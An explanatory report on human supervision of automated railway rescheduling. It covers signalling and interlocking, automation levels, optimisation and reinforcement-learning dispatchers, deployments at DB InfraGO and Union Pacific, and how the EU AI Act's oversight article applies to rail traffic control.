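# Human supervision of autonomous railway traffic control: intervention, explanation, handover and the safety case

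## How railway traffic is controlled, and what full automation changes

Railway traffic control means directing trains over a network so that they take the right route, keep a safe distance apart and run as close to the timetable as conditions allow. A train cannot swerve, and at speed it often needs more distance to stop than its driver can see, so somebody away from the train has to reserve track for it in advance. On a busy network, somebody also has to decide which train gets the track first.

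For much of railway history, signallers controlled trains from lineside boxes, pulling levers that worked the signals and the points (the movable rails that lead a train from one track to another). Electric and then electronic control let railways move this work into regional centres, which run large networks. *AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility network infrastructures* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Swiss Federal Railways (SBB) has more than 12,000 sets of points and 32,000 signals, and that Germany has over 40,000 train journeys a day. SBB plans to raise its capacity by 30% by 2040. Yet when trains run late or break down, people in the centres still work out the new plan mainly by hand, with help from software tools. Railway operators are now exploring AI systems that would decide the order, routes and timing of trains after a disruption and carry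 out those decisions while a person supervises.

### One train through a control area

Signalling differs a good deal from country to country, but the national systems share the control principles that *Railway Signalling Principles* (Pachl, 2021) describes. These can be illustrated by following one regional train towards a junction where a fast train, running a few minutes late, needs the same stretch of track.

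Months earlier, planners gave the regional train a path through the junction. The path sets a track, a platform and a time for each place along the way, and fits between the paths of other trains. On the day, the traffic management system, the software that tracks trains and predicts conflicts between them, compares that plan with the trains' reported positions. It now predicts that both trains will reach the junction at the same time.

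If the regional train goes first, the fast train loses more time behind it. If the regional train waits, some of its passengers miss their connections. The choice falls to the dispatcher, the person who decides the order, routes and timing of trains when the timetable breaks down. Suppose the dispatcher lets the regional train go first. The signaller, who sets routes and authorises train movements in the area, then requests a route for it by selecting on a screen the signal where the route begins and the signal where it ends. (On an ordinary day, software for automatic route setting can make such requests straight from the timetable.)

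The request goes to the interlocking, the safety system that prevents any combination of points and signals that would set conflicting routes. The interlocking checks that no other locked route crosses or joins this one and that detection equipment reports the track ahead clear. It then moves the points, confirms that they are in the right position and locks them before it allows the signal at the start of the route to clear. If the signaller changes the decision when the train is already close, the signal can return to stop at once, but interlockings commonly keep the points locked until the train has passed or has had time to stop. A decision about the order of trains therefore gets harder to reverse as the train approaches.

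The driver sees a proceed signal. On lines with signalling in the cab, a display instead shows a movement authority, which permits the train to run as far as a stated point and gives the permitted speed along the way. The driver controls the train, but train protection equipment on board and beside the track applies the brakes if the train goes too fast or passes the end of its authority. Older systems check the train only at certain places, while newer ones check it continuously.

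### Keeping trains apart and choosing which goes first

Two layers of control governed the regional train's movement. Interlocking and train protection keep trains apart, and traffic management sets the order in which they run. The interlocking at the junction would also have allowed the fast train to go first, because it holds no information about delays or connections. It would have blocked a route into occupied track whatever the dispatcher's reason.

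Staff roles roughly follow these layers. *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) describes the roles at DB InfraGO, the company that manages most of Germany's railway infrastructure. Signallers, whom the paper calls signal setters, handle safety-related work in a compact area with clear boundaries. Dispatchers watch corridors or larger parts of the network and coordinate the signallers' work, usually by telephone. On some railways one person does both jobs.

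The dispatcher's task is hard mostly because local decisions have wider effects. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) points out that on a dense network, a local change in the order of trains affects traffic elsewhere and later on. The dispatcher may have only minutes to decide after an accident or a technical failure, or a few hours when diverting trains around a temporary obstruction.

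Separating the layers also makes it conceivable to hand the dispatcher's task to an AI system. *A Vision of Intelligent Train Control* (Flammini, De Donato and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to self-driving trains. A "doer" drives the train, and a "checker", the train protection, blocks any action that would lead to an unsafe state and brings the train into a safe one. Because the checker is responsible for safety, the doer can meet a lower safety integrity level (the grade for how rarely a safety function may fail dangerously). For traffic control, the argument would be that an AI system may decide the order of trains because the interlocking will reject any dangerous request, so the worst the system could cause is delays.

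An interlocking checks only what it has inputs for. It can detect a train on the track ahead, but it generally cannot detect a dangerously crowded platform, passengers who have climbed down from a stranded train, or smoke in a tunnel that the next train has a valid route through. Control centre staff learn of these hazards by telephone, radio or camera and hold trains back. A traffic management system that acts by itself needs either this information or somebody who has it and can stop the train in time.

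### When the equipment fails

The argument weakens further when the protection itself fails. Engineers design signalling equipment so that a failure stops trains. If a detection circuit in the track breaks, the interlocking treats the section as occupied and keeps the signal at stop, even if the section is empty. This is safe, but traffic would stand still until a technician found the fault.

Railways therefore have rules for degraded mode, in which equipment has failed and staff procedures replace part of the technical protection. The interlocking normally checks that the line is clear, that the points lie correctly and that no other train has permission to enter. In degraded mode, the signaller must first confirm all this by other means, and staff may have to walk out and secure the points by hand. The signaller then authorises the driver to pass the signal at stop. Depending on the railway,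 this authority is a spoken message in a fixed form, which the driver repeats back, or a written order, which the signaller may dictate to the driver. The driver moves off slowly, ready to stop short of anything on the line.

For that one movement, the train's safety depends on what two people have told each other. If the signaller has confused two trains or two tracks, there may be no equipment left to detect the mistake.

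An autonomous traffic management system does not give these authorities, but its decisions affect how many the signaller must give. If it keeps sending trains towards the failed signal because that is still the shortest route, the signaller, already under pressure, has to carry out one procedure after another. Diverting the trains avoids most of these procedures. The order and routing of trains therefore begin to affect safety when the interlocking fails. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, describes fully automated operation as running within predefined safety constraints and fallback mechanisms; on a railway, much of the fallback consists of people following a rule book.

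### Grades of automation describe the driving

Most discussion of railway automation concerns driverless trains, and the industry's best-known scale, the grades of automation (GoA), deals only with how trains are driven and staffed. Flammini and colleagues summarise the five grades as follows. At GoA 0 the driver does everything, and at GoA 1 train protection supports the driver. At GoA 2 equipment drives and stops the train while the driver supervises. GoA 3 trains have no driver, but staff on board deal with emergencies. GoA 4 trains need no staff on board. Metros closed off from their surroundings, for instance by platform screen doors, run at up to GoA 4. On open main lines, automatic driving was still experimental in 2022, with GoA 2 as the first step.

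These grades do not cover who decides the order of trains. That decision is part of a separate function, automatic train supervision, which manages the schedule and coordinates routes. (Here "supervision" means software monitoring trains, not a person monitoring software.) A railway can automate train operation without automating this function, or the reverse. For example, people in a control room may decide where a driverless metro should turn its trains after a breakdown. A main line could instead hand all its rescheduling to an AI system and keep a driver on every train. The drivers would notice only that a signal stays at stop.

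### How much the system decides

A different scale is more useful for traffic control. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing it. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, and the degrees for decisions and actions form a ten-step scale.

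| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to |
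| 10 | Decides and acts alone, and ignores the person |

For supervision, the most important change is between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the system does nothing unless the person acts, whereas at level 6 it acts unless the person stops it. Trains run less punctually when a level 5 dispatcher is busy on the telephone. At level 6, a supervisor who is too busy to respond has in effect agreed to whatever the system chose.

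In DB InfraGO's pilot, an assistant advises the dispatcher. It reads train positions and the routes already locked, computes a plan and shows recommendations, such as changing the order of two trains, in a window beside the main control display. According to Zieger and Richta, the dispatcher reads a recommendation, looks for the trains on the main display and, if the advice seems sensible, telephones the signaller. Gathering and analysing information is highly automated, the decision is at level 4, and people do all of the implementation. This procedure takes too much effort in stressful situations with many conflicts, so recommendations go unused when they would help most. DB InfraGO plans to build the advice into the control display, so that a recommendation the dispatcher accepts appears on the signaller's screen for the signaller to accept or refuse. This would be close to level 5, but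 with approval required from two people.

Joint decision is harder to place on the scale. In the version that Mussi and colleagues outlined in 2025, human and AI both monitor the traffic and both decide on actions. The AI system may help a dispatcher explore alternatives or check the dispatcher's own plan, and the dispatcher checks the system's plans against priorities and facts that the system lacks. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar tool, GridOptions, used in an electricity grid's control room, which presents evidence for and against a range of options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. That would be level 2 or 3. But the scale has no step for a computer that criticises a person's proposal, since on every step the computer either proposes or acts. AI4REALNET, a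 European research project whose partners include SBB and Deutsche Bahn, places human–AI "co-learning" midway between full human control and full AI-based control, according to *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the European Commission's account of the project on CORDIS.

In supervised autonomy, the system decides and acts without approval while a person monitors it and can intervene. This describes levels 6 and 7, and also level 8 if the supervisor keeps asking for information. Levels 9 and 10 do not count as supervised, because the system controls what the person is told.

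A high level of automation is not new to railways. Automatic route setting already acts without approval as long as the trains run to plan. Lamm, Parrilla Ayuso and Díaz Serrano (2024), in *Increase Safety in Regional Networks with Decentralization*, call such software automatic rather than autonomous, because it follows predefined rules and refers the matter to the signaller when trains no longer match the timetable. They define an autonomous system as one that is given a goal and works out how to achieve it, even in unforeseen circumstances. Full automation therefore changes who deals with exceptions. Under supervised autonomy, the software keeps operating when something goes wrong instead of calling a person, and the person has to notice if it is handling the situation badly.

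The person's powers at that point are less settled than the definition suggests. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* uses "human-on-the-loop" for arrangements in which a person can monitor, interrupt, override or reclaim control, and distinguishes these from arrangements in which the person only sets strategic goals and limits. The highly automated rescheduling that Mussi and colleagues (2025) describe has traits of both. Its supervisors review how the system performs and adjust parameters such as priority criteria or delay thresholds. Changing a threshold may improve later decisions, but it is a clumsy way to correct a single current one.

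In the junction example, suppose the system has decided to hold the regional train, and the interlocking has locked the route for the fast one. The supervisor has just heard that a passenger on the regional train needs an ambulance, which is waiting at the next station. The system has no record of the call. What must a supervisor still be able to do once the system decides and acts?

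## How automated rescheduling works and how far it is in use

Rescheduling means changing the order, route, speed or platform of trains during operation to deal with a disruption. An automated system may hold a regional train, for example, because of a fixed rule, a calculation of total delay or the output of a trained neural network. Each of these gives the supervisor different things to check.

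### The rescheduling problem

Researchers have long worked on slightly different versions of this problem, each tied to one railway. *DISPLIB* (Kloster, Luteberget and colleagues, 2025) provides a common definition and test cases from several railways. The input lists the trains that are in an area or due to enter it, with their current positions. Each train has a map of possible steps, each usually the passage through one section of track. Every step has a minimum duration, sometimes an earliest or latest start, and a list of the track sections the train needs to itself.

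A solution consists of a path through each train's map and a start time for every step. The start times determine the order of trains on each section and how long each train waits. Cancelling a train counts as a shortcut out of the area with a high fixed penalty.

A plan is feasible if every train follows a permitted sequence of steps, no passenger train leaves a station early, no two trains occupy a section at once, and there is one consistent order for all the steps in the area. The last condition rules out plans in which two trains facing each other on neighbouring sections swap places in the same instant, which they could otherwise do without ever sharing a section.

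The best plan is the feasible one with the lowest total penalty. A delay can add a penalty for each minute past a threshold, a fixed penalty once the train crosses the threshold, or both. The railway sets these penalties and so decides how much freight delay it will accept to keep an express on time.

Finding the best plan is NP-hard, and Kloster and colleagues point out that finding any feasible plan is NP-hard too. Roughly, this means that no known method solves every case in a time that stays manageable as the cases grow, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Whenever two trains need the same section, one has to go first, so thirty such pairs allow more than a billion combinations. The problem is hard because each choice changes when the trains reach the next sections, and so creates or removes conflicts there. The number of combinations would not be enough to make it hard,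 since a car's navigation system finds the shortest road without trying every road. *Computationally Efficient Dynamic Traffic Optimization Of Railway Systems* (2021) likewise traces the difficulty to either-or decisions such as which train has precedence.

Scheduling trains is similar to scheduling jobs in a factory with several machines. *Train Timetabling on double track and multiple station capacity railway* (2016) treats trains as jobs and stations as machines to prove that its timetabling problem is NP-hard. If the next machine has no room, a finished job stays where it is and blocks the machine behind it, much as a train does at a platform.

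NP-hardness describes the worst case. Software can reschedule trains quickly after many everyday disruptions, but hard cases do occur. In a competition that Kloster and colleagues ran from October 2024 to April 2025, entrants had ten minutes of computing time per case, while live traffic control typically allows one or two. Only a few entrants found feasible plans for every case, and none found the best plan for all of them.

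A poor plan can also end in deadlock, where trains block one another so that none can continue. The simplest example is two trains meeting on a single track with no passing place between them. The interlocking keeps them from colliding, but somebody then has to send one of them back. Guaranteeing freedom from deadlock is NP-hard, according to *Improving Online Railway Deadlock Detection using a Partial Order Reduction* (2021), so a system that relies on approximate methods cannot in general guarantee it. The paper suggests a separate program that checks for approaching deadlocks while trains run. To be useful, the program would have to produce its result within about 10 seconds to a minute.

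### Two trains at a junction

A small invented example shows how the answer depends on the objective and the data. A freight train reaches a junction at 10:00 and occupies it for 5 minutes. An express arrives at 10:01 and needs 2 minutes. If the freight train goes first, the express waits until 10:05. If the express goes first, it clears the junction at 10:03 and the freight train has lost 3 minutes. (This ignores the time that trains lose in braking and accelerating.)

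Now suppose the freight train has a reserved path on a busy line further on. If the railway holds the train at the junction, it misses that path and loses another 25 minutes waiting for the next one.

| Order | Express delay | Freight delay | Total | Total if the held freight train misses its path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freight first | 4 min | 0 min | 4 min | 4 min |
| Express first | 0 min | 3 min | 3 min | 28 min |

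To minimise total delay, the system should send the express first in the simple case, but the freight train first if holding it means a missed path. If a minute of express delay is weighted more than seven times as heavily as a minute of freight delay, the express should again go first, even though the freight train loses 28 minutes.

In practice, it may be uncertain whether the freight train will miss its path. If the probability is p, sending the express first causes an average delay of 3 + 25p minutes. This exceeds 4 minutes once p is above 4%, so even a small risk should change the order.

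The system can account for the missed path only if its data include it. If the busy line is in the next control area, or the software calculates only a short time ahead, the calculation may leave out the 25 minutes. The system will then send the express first, even though its arithmetic is correct.

### Automatic route setting

Fixed rules are the oldest of the three methods. British Rail put a prototype of automatic route setting into service at Three Bridges, south of London, in 1983. From 1989 the software was part of new screen-based control centres, starting with London Liverpool Street.

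The software identifies an approaching train, looks up its route in the timetable and checks whether another train needs the same track at about the same time. If there is no conflict, it sends the route request to the interlocking shortly before the train arrives. If there is a conflict, it applies a priority rule, which may depend on the type of train or how late it is. British versions can use such rules to decide the order of late trains, so they handle some disruption before the signaller has to step in.

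At the invented junction, "first come, first served" sends the freight train first, and "express before freight" sends the express first. Each rule gives the better order in one case and the worse order in the other. Engineers could add a rule for freight trains with a tight path ahead, but they would need to decide how tight the path must be for the rule to apply, and what happens when two such trains meet.

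A supervisor can in principle trace every request to a train position, a timetable entry and a rule, which makes mistakes in the data fairly easy to find. Such mistakes do happen. Early British installations performed worse when inexperienced staff prepared the data, and the railway gave the work to specialists. The supervisor cannot look up how much delay a choice will cause further along the line, because a simple priority rule involves no such estimate.

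### Mathematical optimisation

An optimiser estimates the consequences of sending each train first. Let F and E be the times at which the freight train and the express enter the junction, in minutes after 10:00. Then F must be at least 0, E must be at least 1, and either E ≥ F + 5 if the freight train goes first or F ≥ E + 2 if the express does. A yes-or-no variable selects which of the last two conditions applies. The solver minimises the total delay, F + (E − 1), plus a fixed 25 if the freight train enters too late and misses its path.

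With hundreds of yes-or-no variables, the solver cannot try every combination. It first lets the variables take values between yes and no, which makes the problem much easier. No real plan can have a lower objective value than the solution to this easier problem, so that value is a lower bound. The solver then picks one variable, sets it to yes and then to no, and calculates a new bound for each branch. If a branch's bound is worse than the value of a plan already found, the solver can discard that branch.

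The gap is the difference between the best plan so far and the lower bound. If the best plan causes 100 minutes of delay and the bound is 90, no plan can reduce the delay by more than 10%.

ADA-PMB, DB InfraGO's assistant for dispatchers, uses a snapshot of the traffic to calculate the possible routes and speed profiles for each train. A commercial solver then has 60 seconds to minimise the total delay at customer stops, taking train priorities into account. Zieger and Richta report that the software uses a plan only if its optimality gap is 10% or less. Because trains keep moving during the calculation, the software compares the plan with their current positions before it displays recommendations, each with the time left to carry it out.

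DB InfraGO considered machine learning as the main method and decided against it. It is hard to explain why a learned system chose a particular solution, or to prove that the solution is the best one, and the company has a legal duty to treat competing train operators equally. ADA-PMB still uses machine learning in a minor role. For trains whose previous plan no longer applies, a trained model gives the solver predicted speed profiles as hints. A bad hint may waste some of the 60 seconds, but the plan still has to satisfy every constraint.

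The supervisor of an optimiser can inspect the whole plan, the predicted delays, the weights in the objective and the gap. Engineers can also rerun the model with the opposite order at the junction and compare the objective values. But the gap only measures how close a plan is to the best one in the model. If the model leaves out the freight train's next path, the express-first plan has a gap of zero and still causes 28 minutes of delay.

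### Dividing the problem

No optimiser of this kind can plan an entire national network at once, because computing time grows faster than the number of trains. DB InfraGO therefore divides its network into areas, and neighbouring areas exchange results about the trains that cross the boundary. Zieger and Richta acknowledge that the plans may take several runs to settle, and that the combined result need not be the best for the whole network. A plan for the next 20 minutes is often enough, although single-track lines with distant passing places need a longer plan.

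In *Self-organizing railway traffic management*, Naldini, Oddi and colleagues (2026) divide the problem by train. Software acting for each train finds the other trains, typically about ten, that the train could conflict with in the next 15 minutes, and optimises a plan for that group. Each train's software then compares its plan with its neighbours' plans and, if they clash, switches to a more compatible one, until all neighbours' plans agree. The control centre merges the plans and repairs any remaining conflicts.

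The researchers simulated 35 disrupted scenarios, each with 93 trains, on a 60-kilometre line in northern Italy. Their self-organising method reduced total delay by 28% on average compared with first come, first served. Its advantage was only 4% over a central optimiser given three minutes per decision, and 2% over an improved version that first narrowed down the possible routes. The central optimiser did slightly better than the self-organising method when given an hour per decision, but that is too long for a dispatcher to wait.

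The 28% also comes from an unusually crowded railway. Naldini and colleagues compressed a full day's traffic into seven hours because the real timetable left hardly anything to optimise. On a line with more slack, a simple rule may do almost as well.

The system is only partly explainable to a supervisor in the control centre, although its designers call it fully explainable because it contains no black-box model. The method lets competing train companies keep the cost of their delays secret, even from the software that merges the plans. The supervisor could reconstruct which plans the trains exchanged and why two plans clashed, but could not check whether a company's train had good reason to prefer one plan to another.

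### Multi-agent reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, software improves by trial and error, usually in a simulator. Mussi, Losapio and colleagues set out the standard terms. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, for example the positions of trains and points. The software chooses an *action*, such as stopping a train. The action leads to a new state, and the software receives a number called the *reward*. A *policy* assigns an action, or a probability for each possible action, to every state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

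In the multi-agent version, several decision-makers, called agents, act at the same time. In the railway systems described here, each train has one agent, which observes only part of the state. The next state depends on all the agents' actions, so an agent that always takes the best step for its own train may block other trains.

*Intelligent Railway Capacity and Traffic Management Using Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schneider, Roets and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, developed by Deutsche Bahn with the AI company InstaDeep. Once finished, the software was meant to send its commands to a digital interlocking. Each agent observed the tracks, points and trains ahead of it as a branching tree, with a summary of more distant trains. It could adjust its train's speed and switch the points ahead. It earned a reward of 1 for each requested stop it reached and for arriving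 at its destination. All the agents shared one neural network, which trained on the equivalent of about eight years of traffic in about 72 hours.

This reward penalises delay only indirectly, through a discount factor that makes later rewards worth less. Suppose that a reward loses 1% of its value every 20 seconds and that both trains in the junction example are equally far from their next stop. A 3-minute delay then reduces a reward of 1 to 0.91, a 4-minute delay to 0.89 and a 28-minute delay to 0.43. In each case, the order with the higher total reward for the two trains is also the one with the lower total delay. But if the freight train's next stop is two hours away, its reward is worth less than 0.03 even without a delay, so holding it barely reduces the total. The discount factor would then give freight trains a low priority that nobody had deliberately chosen.

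Schneider and colleagues tested their system in a detailed simulation of the railway around Magdeburg, with 29 stations and 343 kilometres of track. In 72 scenarios with 17 to 41 trains, 94% of train runs reached all their stops and their destination. The figure was again 94% when they blocked a busy track in the middle of the network. A weak baseline, which ran every train at the highest permitted speed on a randomly chosen route without coordinating them, completed only about 15% of runs in either case. They did not compare the system with an optimiser or a dispatcher.

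Even at 94%, about one run in 17 remains incomplete, and staff on a real railway would have to sort out those trains by hand. The system took less than 30 seconds to calculate schedules covering an average of 42 minutes of traffic, and the computing time rose roughly in proportion to the number of trains.

A later method is designed to avoid congestion by controlling when trains enter the network. In *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations*, Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues (2026) used Flatland, an open-source simulator in which trains move from cell to cell on a grid. They call their approach semi-hierarchical because it trains two policies that act in sequence. The first decides whether a waiting train should set off. Once the train is running, the second decides at each set of points whether to keep to the planned route, deviate or stop. Both policies learned by imitating successful runs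 generated by a search program.

The researchers compared this method with four others in 50 random simulations at each of five levels of difficulty, from 7 trains to 80. At the two easiest levels, a conventional planner that routes trains one after another brought the most trains to their destinations. The learned method overtook it as traffic grew, but with 80 trains only about half arrived, and delays were also higher. On average no more than four trains ended in deadlock, largely because the first policy kept many of the others from setting off. The conditions were harder for two of the other methods, which their developers had designed and tested with trains of mixed speeds. In these simulations all trains ran at the same speed, which put more of them on the track at once.

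This method would make cancellations difficult for a supervisor to prevent, because they result from repeated decisions to let a train wait until too little time is left for the journey. The system never makes a separate decision to cancel, so the supervisor has to notice the pattern while there is still time for the train to run.

With a learned policy, the supervisor can inspect the network's input and the action it chose. Deutsche Bahn's network also estimated the future reward of each possible action, and a display could show these estimates. But if holding the freight train scored slightly higher than letting it go, the supervisor could not tell from the scores whether the network had taken the missed path into account. Engineers can test the policy on thousands of simulated disruptions to measure how often it does well, but these tests don't show why it held this particular train.

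### What railways use today

Kloster and colleagues still described manual dispatching as current practice in 2025. The main exception is dispatching by fixed rules. Automatic route setting operates on many of Britain's busiest lines, including those out of London Paddington and Liverpool Street. Other British control centres, including some that look just as modern, do not use it.

ADA-PMB is in daily use, but it only gives advice. In 2025 it covered six areas with between 500 and 2,200 train journeys a day. Some had only urban trains, and others had a mix of urban, regional, long-distance and freight traffic. Zieger and Richta report positive feedback and some effect on operations but give no punctuality figures. Railway Gazette's *DB InfraGO embraces artificial intelligence to support train dispatchers* reports that DB InfraGO is rolling out the tool and aims for a fully digital workflow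 by 2027. Staff would still approve each recommendation in that workflow, which requires a new central control system to go live first.

The results above for learned and self-organising systems all come from simulation. Railway research on large language models has concentrated on tasks other than rescheduling. *LLM4Rail* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model for passenger services, such as recommending meals on board, and *A Driver Advisory System Based on Large Language Model for High-speed Train* (2025) uses one to advise drivers. Neither tests whether a language model can put trains in a workable order, and a fluent answer would not be evidence that a plan satisfies the constraints.

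Suppliers sell optimisers that can act without approval. In a sales presentation, Siemens (2021) offered its TPS.live software for both assisted and automated dispatching. In the automated version, the dispatcher "supervises routes and solution". This description is close to supervised autonomy, but the presentation does not show that any railway uses the software that way.

The clearest claim of actual use comes from Union Pacific, an American freight railway, which announced that by late 2021 its 32,000-mile system would be the largest railway network in the world "automated with an optimization-based movement planner". The software, from the company OptRail, plans where trains should meet and pass one another. It went into service that November. Citing a company press release, *UP implements OptRail's AMP technology* (Progressive Railroading, 2021) reported that the software may in some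 cases correct potential problems without involving a dispatcher. In those cases it both decides and acts on a main line. All of this evidence comes from company statements made in 2021. "In some cases" could mean one decision in ten or one in a thousand, so dispatchers could still be making nearly all the decisions.

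## What law and regulators require

A railway in the European Union that lets software decide the order of its trains without human approval has to consider both railway safety law, which applies whatever equipment the railway uses, and the newer AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires that people can oversee a high-risk AI system, override its output and stop it, does not apply directly to railway traffic control, however the software is classified. Railway legislation could still impose its requirements indirectly.

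The Act covers only "AI systems", which infer from their inputs how to produce an output. This includes a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but probably not automatic route setting by fixed rules, because the Act's recitals exclude software that only executes rules written by people. The status of optimisers is less clear. Commission guidance from 2025 excludes some established optimisation methods, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lists systems "based on search and optimisation" among AI technologies for assessment bodies.

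Most of the Act's obligations concern high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because Annex III lists its use or because it is a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I.

### Railways are not on the list of critical infrastructure

Annex III includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, but it does not name railways. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that the list is exhaustive and that only a formal amendment can extend it, so railways cannot be included by analogy.

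The rules therefore treat road and rail oddly differently. The European Commission counts a system that monitors road traffic and adjusts traffic lights as a safety component. If a member state has designated the road authority as a critical entity, Article 14 will apply to a new system of that kind from 2 December 2027. A railway control centre could run a comparable system for trains without coming under Annex III. Adding a human supervisor would not change how either system is classified, because classification depends on the system's purpose.

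### Is a system that only requests routes a safety component?

Section B of Annex I to the EU AI Act lists the Rail Interoperability Directive, (EU) 2016/797, as point 17 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Annex I*). Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by a law listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and that law requires a third party to assess the product.

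A component is a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council clarified the definition by excluding systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

Rescheduling software is meant to keep trains punctual, so whether it counts as a safety component depends on what happens when it fails. The European Commission's guidance on Annex I treats software that optimises combustion in a gas appliance as a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. It excludes software that optimises the heating schedule, because a failure only leaves people cold or with a higher bill. A supplier would argue that a traffic management system is more like the heating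 schedule software, because with the interlocking in place the worst result is a late train.

The guidance on Annex III gives this some support. It tells assessors to consider whether a backup system protects the infrastructure directly and could prevent the harm, which fairly describes an interlocking. But traffic lights normally have their own protection against showing green to conflicting streams, and the Commission still treats the software that adjusts them as a safety component. It distinguishes this software from analysis tools that do not directly trigger changes in traffic management. A system that sends its own route requests belongs with the traffic-light software.

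An interlocking also cannot detect some dangers. The European Commission counts a system as endangering people if it "prevents a protective response" or enables a hazardous operation. Suppose a supervisor learns of smoke in a tunnel and instructs the traffic management system to hold the next train. If a software fault drops the instruction and the system requests the route anyway, the interlocking will grant it as long as the track is clear. This is a malfunction that can lead directly to injury. If nobody has entered the smoke report into the system, it is harder to call the result a malfunction, because software that never had the information has arguably worked as designed.

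A system that only requests routes is probably not a safety component just because it chooses the order of trains, but it probably becomes one if staff rely on it to keep trains out of danger. Railways could reduce that reliance by giving the supervisor a separate way to block a line. Courts need not accept this reading, and the Commission's guidelines were still a draft in May 2026.

It is also uncertain whether the software meets the condition on third-party assessment. Under the Interoperability Directive, independent assessors called notified bodies verify structural subsystems, such as trackside signalling. Traffic planning and management belong to a functional subsystem, "operation and traffic management", which consists largely of procedures and has no comparable verification. Software that a railway buys separately for its control centre may therefore not meet the condition. A supplier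 that sells the planner and the interlocking as one signalling installation would find it harder to argue that the condition is not met, because the Directive defines trackside signalling broadly enough to include equipment that commands train movements.

### Neither answer brings in Article 14

Article 2(2) limits which of the Act's provisions apply to high-risk systems covered by the laws in Section B. In the version that the European Parliament and Council adopted in 2026, these systems are subject only to Article 6(1) on classification, Article 60a on real-world testing, and Articles 102 to 112, which contain amendments to other laws and final provisions. Rules on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised test environments, also apply once the sector's own law has incorporated the Act's requirements for high-risk AI.

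| Classification of the traffic management system | Consequence under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Not a safety component | Not high-risk; the railway and the supplier must support their staff's AI literacy |
| Safety component, but no third-party assessment required | The same |
| Safety component, with third-party assessment required | High-risk, but Article 14 does not apply directly; future railway rules must take it into account |

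Read literally, Article 2(2) removes even the general duty to support AI literacy for the system in the last row, where the risk is highest. Lawmakers may have expected railway law to fill the gap.

The AI Act reaches railways indirectly through Article 106, which adds a paragraph to the Interoperability Directive. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 106* sets out what the Commission must do when it adopts objectives and technical specifications for interoperability, the EU's common technical and operating rules for railways. If these concern AI systems that are safety components, the Commission must take into account the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements, in Articles 8 to 15, include human oversight.

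"Take into account" is a weak obligation. The European Parliament and Council moved machinery to Section B in the same regulation, but required the Commission to adopt acts that reflect the requirements and apply by 2 August 2028. They set no such deadline for railways. A recital says only that the sectoral laws will incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course".

The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, and Article 106 has applied since that day. The classification rule for products under Annex I applies from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. No oversight duty for traffic control therefore begins on that date unless railway legislation has created one by then.

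Control centres may encounter Article 14 sooner through trials. The new Article 60a lets member states allow real-world testing of high-risk systems that come under Section B, including railway systems, with the stated aim of checking them against Articles 8 to 15. Before using this option, a member state must set out detailed requirements in a national framework and notify the Commission of it.

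### Article 14 at a traffic control desk

The Omnibus left Article 14 unchanged. If a future railway specification adopted the article, the *provider*, usually the system's supplier, would be responsible for most of the work. The *deployer*, here the infrastructure manager, would have to put some of the measures into practice.

**Paragraphs 1 and 2** require a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Delay is not one of these risks. Supervisors would be exercising oversight in this sense if they released the regional train so that its sick passenger could reach an ambulance. If they released it to save a connection, that would be ordinary traffic control, and the railway would have to decide for itself whether to allow it.

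Paragraph 3 requires the measures to match the risk, the system's autonomy and its context. The provider builds them into the system where technically feasible, or identifies measures for the deployer to carry out. For example, a supplier might build in a command that holds one train and specify how many trains one supervisor can watch. The railway would then have to provide enough supervisors to stay within that limit.

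**Paragraph 4** lists what the people who oversee the system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- *Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies (point a).* The supervisor needs to know where the system's information ends, which may be at the boundary of the control area. The display also has to reveal slow failures, such as a train that the system keeps holding back.

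- *Stay aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much (point b).* The Act mentions recommendations in particular. At a desk where the system acts by itself there is no recommendation to accept, and over-reliance means that the supervisor stops checking. A warning in the training course might satisfy the wording of this point while changing little about what people do on a quiet night shift.

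- *Interpret the output correctly (point c).* The supervisor should not take an optimality gap of zero as proof that the plan suits the real traffic. A signal held at stop may be a deliberate decision or the result of a missing train position, and the supervisor has to be able to tell which.

- *Disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system (point d).* This applies "in any particular situation", so it would not be enough to let supervisors change delay thresholds for the whole area. They would need a command for the single train. Even then, they could not immediately reassign track that the interlocking has locked for an approaching train.

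- *Intervene, or halt the system in a safe state (point e).* The Act mentions a "stop" button. In traffic control it is unclear what that button should stop. If the system merely sends no more route requests, trains continue to the end of their existing authorities and then wait at signals, possibly in a tunnel. If every signal returns to stop at once, some trains brake hard and more of them end up between stations. The supplier would have to define the safe state and say who sets routes afterwards.

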